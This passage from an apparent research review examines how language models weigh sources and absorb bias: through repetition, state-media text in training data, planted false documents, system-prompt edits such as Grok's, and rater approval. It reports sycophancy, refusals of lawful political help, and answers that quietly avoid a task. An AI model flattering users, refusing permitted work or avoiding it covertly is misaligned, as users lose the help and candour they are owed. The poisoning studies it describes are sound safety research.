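A model's answers about which sources are credible are also an imperfect guide to which ones it favors when facts conflict. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, without presenting a disputed fact, and compared the replies with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction. In 38, about a fifth, it produced the opposite preference, which would have misled an auditor who only asked the model to rank its sources.

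### Whether a second-hand report deserves full weight

In the main experiment of Ashkinaze and colleagues, the model had only a user's word that the outlet had given the figure. A sensible reasoner would discount that, since the user might be mistaken or lying, but the discount should only shrink the difference between good and bad outlets, not remove it. Suppose one outlet is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and another 60% of the time, and that the user reports an outlet's answer faithfully half the time and otherwise makes one up at random. The user's reports are then right 72.5% of the time for the first outlet and 55% for the second. The gap has halved from 35 points to 17.5, but the reasoner should still update more on a report attributed to the better outlet.

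The discount should be largest when a good outlet is said to have claimed something absurd, because the outlet was probably misquoted. Four fifths of the claims in the experiment were wrong by a factor of two or three, so this discount could have hidden some of the models' discernment.

The researchers tested the objection on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In one version, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the outlet gave the figure. In the other, they presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04 in both versions, no better than before. Hearsay therefore doesn't explain the failure in these two models, though both are small and neither version involved a real search.

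Newer models respond to the difference between a fact and a rumour. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models estimate the probability of an everyday conclusion, then gave them one more sentence that should raise or lower it. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The new sentence began with "Here is something else you learned" half the time and "Someone said that" the other half.

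The 15 set-ups included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all current in late 2026. In every set-up, the new sentence moved the estimates in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of the 15, including those with the three newest models, "someone said" made the movement 2 to 9 points smaller.

Jhang does not say how large the discount should be, because the data give only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate. But "someone said" also made the estimate more likely to move the wrong way in the seven set-ups for which Jhang reports this result, including those with the three newest models, and that does look like an error. A doubtful report should move the estimate less than a reliable one, but in the same direction, unless the speaker is more likely to say the thing when it is false, and nothing in the prompt suggested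 that.

These results are compatible with those on news outlets, since a model can discount information for being second-hand and still treat the outlets that supplied it much the same.

### When the prompt states the source's accuracy

Ashkinaze and colleagues relied on what the models already knew about real outlets. Guo and colleagues avoided this by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt. They gave a model four-option questions and told it which answer an independent predictor had picked, how often that predictor was right, and that its mistakes were random. They ran each question up to several hundred times and measured how much this hint changed the log-odds that the model's final answer matched the predictor's.

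The table shows the average change for two small models, beside the change that Bayes' rule requires.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

As a source's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, its effect on the log-odds of the answer it gives should grow by 5.89. The effect grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen gave the 95% source almost exactly the right weight, but it gave the 5% source more than half as much. If a model would choose an option 25% of the time without a hint, a hint for that option from the 5% source should lower that to 5%. An effect as large as Qwen's would raise it to 81%, and one as large as Gemma's would raise it to 60%. Both models even moved towards the answer of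 a predictor with a stated accuracy of zero.

These figures measure how often a model gave an answer, which can differ from how likely it rates that answer to be true. If a model always picks the option it rates most likely, a small change in its estimates can switch its answer completely, so the figures may exaggerate the size of a shift. That exaggeration can't explain why the models moved in the wrong direction.

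The models could move away from an answer when told bluntly that it was wrong. When a professor said that the answer was not a particular option, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. An accuracy of 5% is also evidence against the predictor's choice, but the models had to infer this and did not. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift toward the hinted answer was still slightly positive, at 0.44 in both models. When the hint appeared in a web excerpt, a warning not to rely on its suggested answer reduced the shift by between 1.0 and 2.0, but left it between 1.0 and 2.1.

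The models also gave generous weight to sources with no stated accuracy. "My dog thinks the answer is" followed by an option raised that option's log-odds by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. By Bayes' rule, a source would deserve that much weight if it were right 79% of the time for Qwen's increase, or 73% for Gemma's. Some of the models' written reasoning appealed to the dog's intuition. Both models gave a professor more weight than the dog, as much as is due to a source that is right 94% of the time in Qwen and 91% in Gemma.

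Guo and colleagues also showed one way that training could produce such behaviour. They gave a small neural network the same reward for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, but followed the informative one more. They do not claim that Qwen and Gemma learned the behaviour this way.

The models in these experiments have only about 2 to 4 billion parameters, because hundreds of attempts at each question would cost too much on larger ones. Leading models may not share their failure to use a number printed in the prompt. Some of the results may also have an innocent explanation, since a person who adds a suggested answer to a question may want the model to adopt it. In some of the written reasoning, the models treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction.

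### Rank and repetition

Schuster and colleagues told their models what kind of source each fact came from but gave no accuracy figures. One fact might come from a civil registry in an invented town and the contradictory one from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of each answer, compared with showing the same two facts without them. The facts and sources were all fictional, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them.

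The 13 models ranked sources very similarly. On average, government bodies came first, then newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Details about people, such as age, sex or an academic title, had only a weak effect.

This ranking is a reasonable default, but it isn't always correct. Schuster and colleagues note that interest groups can capture institutions, and that an individual can know more than a newspaper. A model that ranked sources only by type would wrongly place the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* above the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on atomic submarines. Americans in a 1951 study found Oppenheimer more credible on that subject.

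Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers set a government source against a social media user and showed the user's table of facts twice. This added no new source or observation, but support for the user's version rose by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 models now preferred it. Repeating a table with no source had a similar effect. Psychologists call the human version of this the illusory truth effect.

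A second user who independently makes the same claim does add evidence. Suppose the registry is right 90% of the time and each user 60%. The probability that the registry's version is correct is then 86% if one user contradicts it and 80% if two independent users do. When Schuster and colleagues put the second user's claim in a separate table, support moved by 34 points. When they listed both users above a single table, it moved by 6, and the models still sided with the government. The evidence was the same in both cases, so most of the larger shift came from the repeated text.

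This matters for models that search the web, where one press release may appear on fifty sites. Unlike NARS, these language models kept no record of where each claim came from, and their answers depended on how often the words appeared.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition strengthened their original ranking of sources, but in most cases did not fully restore it. Extra training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give its original answer even when a table was repeated, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33 points to 7. The method also worked on kinds of source that were not used in the training.

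The forced choice between two answers may make the models look more credulous than they are in practice. A good reasoner would admit that two equally plausible facts with no sources give no basis for choosing. But when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less. All 13 are open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and they had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped them notice a repeated table.

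### How far a track record carries

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested whether larger models are more likely to believe a source on one subject if it has a good record on another. Six models read about a fictional river village where two men forecast each week whether the water would be high or low. A twenty-week log showed that one had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then estimated the probability of various claims, each endorsed by the better forecaster, the worse one or nobody.

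The table gives a model's credence in a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it minus its credence when the worse one did, in percentage points.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
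| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the log for new forecasts, and so did better than the two small models that Guo and colleagues tested. After twenty weeks, a Bayesian who began with no view of either man's accuracy would rate the better forecaster 86% accurate and the worse 50%. If the next forecast was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the difference would be 36 points. Sonnet and Qwen came close to that figure, while the differences for GPT-5 and Llama were about half that size or less.

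The other claims were explanations of local events, such as whether a summer fever came from the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. Five models applied the forecaster's record to claims about natural causes, but none applied much of it to claims about spiritual ones. This could be partly because the models initially gave the spiritual explanations a probability of 7% or less. But if they had applied the record in full, the better forecaster's word would have raised the probability of a claim from 5% to about 25%.

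Guan repeated the test with each model playing a villager in a world where spirits exist. The gap closed in Qwen but remained in the other four models.

It is hard to say how much a source's record on one subject should count on another. Someone who reads a river well has shown some care and honesty, but that is weak evidence that they know what causes a fever. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the river record as much weight on fevers and similar events as on the river, which seems too much. Llama gave it almost no weight on those events and may have been closer to right.

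When the better forecaster credited his success to a river spirit, all six models gave less weight to what he said about natural causes, by roughly 5 to 18 points, although the log was the same. This is defensible, because someone who is wrong about why his forecasts succeed may also be wrong about fevers.

The models' behaviour in another experiment from the same paper is harder to defend. Guan showed them grand but meaningless statements about the cosmos, attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found such statements more credible from the scientist, but the models judged them more credible from the spiritual leader in ten of twelve tests. When Guan rewrote the statements in the equally meaningless vocabulary of physics, the models judged them more credible from the scientist in ten of the twelve tests. The models seem to have favoured statements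 whose vocabulary matched the speaker, which has little to do with whether a statement is true. Guan used only two statements of each kind, and eight village events, so other wording might change the results.

### How much evidence stands behind a claim

*Same Answer, Different Future* measures how firmly a model holds an estimate by how many new observations the estimate is worth. Suppose a coin has come up heads in 32 of 64 tosses, and 12 of the next 16 are heads. A reasoner who gives the old tosses their full weight raises its estimate of heads from 50% to 55%. One that treats them as only 16 tosses raises it to 62.5%. Working backwards from a model's answers gives the weight it put on the old evidence.

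Like repetition, the layout of a prompt affected how much weight models gave to evidence. When a prompt listed 64 tosses one by one, nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated them as if there were between 20 and 53, depending on the model. When it gave only the totals, the range was 9 to 151. Both forms contain the same evidence and should have the same weight. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

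Some prompts gave a source's track record and its stated chance of heads instead of the tosses. A rational reasoner would discount a source with a poor record from the start, and would drop any source's figure if the results kept conflicting with it. Of the six models the researchers could run on their own computers, only Qwen3 32B did both. Llama 3.1 8B kept to the stated figure whatever the results when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses. When asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, which has the same answer, it gave the figure as much weight as 54 tosses.

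Reasoning in writing fixed most of the problem with tosses. When three of the models worked through the question before answering, they wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and calculated from the sum. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses in either form.

In the same test, two of three leading models of late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, gave the 64 tosses close to their full weight, whether listed or summarised. The third, GPT-6 Sol, gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so its good result may come from the same written arithmetic. That method suits coin tosses because the prompt contains every number the model needs. News reports seldom include the number of independent observations behind them, so a model that reasons just as carefully about the news still has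 to estimate that number first.

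## How training data bring bias in

Pre-training rewards a language model for predicting what people write. Their writing is a good guide to the truth only if they record events about equally often regardless of the outcome.

Suppose a country has a good harvest in half of all years. If its newspapers report every harvest accurately, a model trained on them will learn to expect a good harvest half the time. If the newspapers are allowed to report only good harvests, every report is still true, but the model will learn that the country's harvests are good. If they announce a good harvest every year regardless of the actual harvest, a Bayesian who knew this would ignore the announcements, but a model trained to predict text minimizes its training loss by learning to repeat them.

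Repetition strengthens the effect, because the training penalty counts every copy of a text that developers fail to delete. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examined this by further training models on text that repeated chosen false statements. These statements could change a model's answers even when they didn't dominate the text. They also tended to replace the model's earlier belief completely, whereas a calibrated reasoner would usually become less certain after seeing conflicting reports.

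A government that controls the press can use omission and repetition together. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the fullest evidence that this already affects language models. Five of its six linked studies are about China.

### Chinese state media in the training data

China's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers print as news. Waight and colleagues had 530,694 articles traceable to such scripts, and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages, with nearly 190 million documents in Chinese.

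About 3.1 million of those documents, or 1.64%, shared enough wording with the state articles to suggest copying, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a reader who judged each page by its address would not recognise most of the state's wording.

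OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested the models for traces of it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it could supply the rest. Five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the state's text, but it doesn't show that the text changed the opinions in their answers.

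### Training a model on more of it

To test for an effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web text with the state articles removed. All the copies then had the same training, in English, in how to answer questions.

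The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 general web pages answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

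This is the only one of the six studies that changed a model's training data, so it is the only direct evidence that state text can cause slant. A repetition with Llama 3.1 supports the finding. The study doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and models retain late material best, whereas a commercial model's training data mixes such articles with far more other text.

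### The same question in two languages

The extra training most affected answers in Chinese and in languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese. So if commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with the answers translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each prompt had used. For 70 questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

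The researchers then used language models as judges to test more systems. GPT-3.5 gave the more favourable answer to the Chinese prompt 73% of the time and GPT-4o 84%, while Claude Sonnet did so 69% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 88%, so greater capability had not reduced the gap. The same pattern appeared with 822 prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

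These audits show that the language of the question changes the answer, because the researchers varied nothing else, but they don't show why. Scripted news is one possible cause, but many people who write in Chinese may also sincerely approve of their government, and critics may keep quiet. The Llama experiment partly separates these explanations, because scripted news had more effect than ordinary Chinese text, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in GPT-4o comes from each.

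The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Four models answered 4,941 prompts about these countries, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the national-language answers tended to favour its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

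This result is correlational. Countries with a controlled press also differ in wealth, in how much text they put online, and in what private citizens dare to write. But some simpler explanations fail. The pattern held when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It was also specific to questions about the country itself, so the models were not just more favorable to every government in the languages of those countries.

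Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They also report that the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the survey of 37 countries gave the same results with the newest models available at publication. The evidence that state text reaches commercial models and can slant them is strong, but how much it contributes remains uncertain.

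An institution can have this kind of influence without intending to deceive. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health agencies also shape what models say in their countries' languages, which is useful to a parent who wants the local schedule.

### State media's share of the web

A government's text has more influence where there is less other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured this by collecting 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training sets made from web pages. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, so they also separated outlets by whether their editors answer to the government. The last column of the table is the product of their two figures.

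| Language | State media's share of web pages | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

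State media make up 1.0% of the text in Russian and only 0.2% in Chinese, because both languages have so much other text. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, which would miss the copied wording that made up most of the earlier total. In other languages too, state media may have more influence than the table suggests.

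State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but controlled outlets produced 93% of those pages, up from 39% of state media pages in 2013. Part of the rise comes from the researchers applying 2025 labels to every year, since a large American agency had just moved into the controlled group. With labels from 2022, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers, many of which began to block the programs that collect web pages for training, while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. Publishers who want payment for their work withdraw it without any censor's involvement, which leaves a larger share of the training data to outlets that want only readers.

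A model that searches the web retrieves the same sources it was trained on. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, and let them consult either Wikipedia or state media. Wikipedia articles brought the models' English answers closer to Wikipedia's own position in seven of eight set-ups, while state media moved them further from it in eight of sixteen. Mixing articles from all the countries in a dispute made a model's answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, so the more consistent answers were not more accurate by that standard.

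Developers can remove sources they distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for its open model. Tilde blocked websites known for Russian propaganda but still found a good deal of it in the remaining text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. This probably removed much propaganda, but also any honest Russian writing on the same subjects.

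### Human errors of judgement

Training text also contains its writers' habits of thought. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists this as one cause of the errors that models share with people. Two of the best known are anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it, and framing, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a treatment sounds better when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate.

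Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage of training produces such errors. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of example answers used to train each one to follow instructions. They trained each model on both sets separately and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same example answers.

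Later training still mattered. After pre-training, OLMo showed no tendency to misjudge arguments whose conclusions are hard to believe, but after instruction training the tendency was strong. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pre-training creates a hidden tendency that later training brings out. But the two models also differ in size and design, so the similarity within each pair may not come entirely from the pre-training text.

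One might hope that a model would catch these errors if it reasoned before answering, as people sometimes do. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four developers on 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario came with and without a manipulation. In a typical anchoring test from the same collection, the manipulated version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget, and then asks how much to allocate. The score for each bias is

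bias score = k × (average choice with the manipulation − average choice without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. Anchoring scored 0.16, which on a scale of eleven options is a shift of 1.6 options towards the anchor. It was the only one of the six biases that clearly ran in the human direction. Framing scored −0.34, so the wording affected the models' choices in the opposite way to people's. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, scored −0.59, but the five scenarios disagreed too much for a firm conclusion.

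The framing result doesn't fit well with the idea that models simply copy human errors. Kraishan suggests that later training, in which people reward answers that look rational, may have pushed the models past neutrality and into the opposite bias. This reversal is still a bias because the choice depends on something irrelevant, but an auditor who looked only for the human version would miss it.

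Reasoning did not help. The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.03 further from zero than those of comparable models that answered at once, which could be chance. Anchoring was equally strong whether or not models reasoned at length. Telling them to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about 0.015, which could also be chance.

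*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in simulated price negotiations, where reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. The task may explain the difference. A buyer who thinks about a seller's opening price has an obvious reason to distrust it, while a number in a manager's question might hint at what the organisation expects. Kraishan's test was also limited to five scenarios for each bias and to fairly short reasoning, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens in any scenario. Together, the results suggest that reasoning removes a bias only when it leads the model to notice the cause.

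### Whether a model can learn whom to trust

Optimists reply that a good predictor of text has to learn who writes what, since a government newspaper and an independent one would continue the same sentence differently. A model that can tell them apart, they argue, could also weigh their claims differently and learn from propaganda what the government wants people to think without adopting that view.

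Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) produced a small version of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. One kind was sentences stating which string stood for which person, each beginning with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The other kind was questions and answers about the strings. From these, the model could work out that sentences with one tag were always right and sentences with the other were always wrong.

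The researchers then trained the model on new sentences with both tags, but without any questions and answers. The tag was now the only clue to whether a sentence was right, and using it did not lower the training loss. Even so, the model later answered questions about the new strings better when the reliable tag had introduced them, because it had learned to absorb more from the source with the better record.

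The effect was small. It first appeared in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones, which favours the optimists. It was weaker when the tags were less reliable signs of accuracy, and real sources are never perfectly reliable. In one test the model learned even more from text with a tag it had never seen than from text with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

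Developers can make sources easier to recognise by putting a label on each document. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained with a detailed label before each document, such as its web address or a fine-grained quality score, needed 60 billion tokens of text to match one trained normally on 100 billion. Broad labels made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a special token at the start of invented biographies helped a model memorise them. Models evidently can use information about sources, but these experiments measured how fast they learned and didn't test whether they resisted falsehoods.

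Later tests have mostly found that models resist false training data less than optimists expected. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. Rewriting the documents to attribute the claim to respected real institutions, fictional ones, or no particular source made no difference to how far the model adopted it. How clearly the documents stated the claim and how consistent they were with each other mattered much more.

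That result may understate what models can do, because all 40,000 documents agreed. Even if each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, together they would be overwhelming evidence to a reader who treated them as independent. A fairer test would include good sources that disagree with bad ones.

Models can fail to learn even from an explicit warning, which should be easier to use than a name. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) reports that models trained on documents with notes before and after the text, stating that it was fiction, called the claims fictional only about 9% of the time. The paper's remedy is an extra module that edits each training update so that the model learns the content as fiction. The module works on documents it has not seen before, but someone still has to decide which documents need it.

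A model's existing knowledge protects it from false training data better than labels do. When Slocum and colleagues taught the model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, it used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile in this way, as we would expect from the flat-Earth argument. The model mostly kept plausible falsehoods about recent events or technical details, even when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles.

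### When the contrary evidence is missing

To discount an unreliable source, a model needs evidence that the source is unreliable. Krasheninnikov's model got this evidence from the questions and answers. A model trained on a controlled press needs other accounts of the same events, perhaps from exiles, foreign reporters or trade records. It also has to recognise the state's wording when it appears on an ordinary website.

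Contrary evidence in the training data is not always enough to remove a bias. GPT-4o's training data included plenty of English-language criticism of the Chinese government, yet the model still gave more favourable answers about it in Chinese. A coherent reasoner would hold the same credence in a claim in every language. Unless GPT-4o was deliberately adjusting its tone to its readers, the gap is therefore an error, which a more capable machine could find by comparing its answers to the same question in both languages.

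A machine can do less about bias if nobody wrote the contrary evidence down. Suppose the harvest fails in one year in five, and this year the newspapers don't mention a failure. If a free press leaves only 5% of failures unreported, that silence should lower the probability of a failed harvest from 20% to 1%. If a controlled press leaves 95% unreported, the probability should fall only to 19%. A machine that knows about the censorship can avoid wrongly lowering its estimate to 1%, but it can't tell whether this year's harvest failed.

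To correct for censorship, an AGI needs evidence that the censors overlooked, such as a rise in grain imports or a gap in a later census. A large failure usually leaves several such traces. But there may be no trace of what an official said in a closed meeting, or of what people thought of their government when they could not safely say so. In those cases, even an AGI that weighs its sources carefully can at best say that the answer is unknown.

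## How designers and user approval bring bias in

The people who build and run a model influence both what it learns and how it answers. A model may infer from grain imports that a harvest failed and still answer that the harvest was good. Builders and operators choose its training data, as Tilde did when it deleted Russian documents on geopolitics. They also write rules for its behaviour, reward the answers that raters prefer, and give it standing instructions. Governments can tell them what answers the model may give.

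### From written rules to answers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its three goals are to make models useful to users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. The last goal could conflict with candour, since a true statement can cause a lawsuit or a scandal.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. OpenAI sets the outer limits on a model's behaviour, companies that build products on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the limits set by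 both.

Written rules affect a model only through training or instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes both methods. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also puts rules about political balance in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The company has found that these rules can make a substantial difference, although the model doesn't always follow them.

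A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, and users often can't see it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover other companies' products. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that outside developers may override the default of objectivity, as long as they don't intentionally deceive people. Anthropic likewise lets outside developers configure Claude to reflect their own values.

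### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts publicly on the social network X, so outsiders can see when its behaviour changes. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

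In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed a faulty update, active for 16 hours, that had also given Grok older instructions to be engaging and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these older instructions had led Grok to echo extremist users.

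xAI said that the July fault lay outside the underlying language model, and the change in May was to the prompt alone. A few sentences of instructions can therefore change what a model asserts without any new evidence or any retraining. A user who had carefully measured Grok's reliability in April could not have relied on that record in May.

### What governments require

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring language models bought by US federal agencies to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order's examples of ideological distortion come from the political left, chiefly from diversity and inclusion policies. Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least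 biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

The order gave developers another reason to show that their models were neutral. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's publication of its political tests that November in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic had been reporting assessments of political bias since February 2025, before the order, so government pressure can't be the whole explanation.

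China's rules go further. Since 2023, they have required providers of public-facing models to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether models' refusals follow the same political lines. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, each in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese-developed and four US-developed models refused to help.

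| Setting of the request | Chinese-developed models | US-developed models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the petition was in Chinese cities. General caution can't explain the difference, since the activity was identical.

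The Chinese-developed models also refused requests to organise people in support of a government more often (53.7%) than requests to criticise one (41.7%). Research has found that Chinese social media censors similarly tolerate some complaints but suppress posts that could lead people to organise.

The firm finding is that each model's refusals differ when only the place names change. Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese law caused the refusals. Training data or overcautious safety training might have contributed, and the US-developed models showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The overall difference between the two groups of models was too uncertain to show that the Chinese ones are especially reluctant to discuss politics in general.

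A refusal is not a false statement, so it doesn't affect a model's calibration. It also doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese-developed models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four did so without refusing, and correctly classified 95.2% of the purely critical requests as involving no organisation. Those three models could distinguish criticism from organisation but didn't apply that distinction when deciding whom to help.

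Counting only open refusals also understates the restriction, and would have made the models look much more helpful in Chinese than they were. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests avoided the task without openly declining it, compared with 2% in English.

### How rewarding approval produces sycophancy

A model can also become biased without anyone wanting it to take a side. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to, can arise when the people who rate answers slightly prefer agreeable ones.

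In a common form of post-training, raters compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. This reward model gives each answer a score, such that

probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose that one answer agrees with a rater's mistaken opinion and the other politely corrects it. If raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, its score will be higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight β, for moving too far from the original model. If the model chooses between these two answers, the best it can do under this reward is

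new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(difference in score/β)

When β is 1, a model that agreed half the time before training ends up agreeing 60% of the time, as often as the raters preferred. When β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model agrees 98% of the time, so training can turn a mild human preference into nearly constant agreement.

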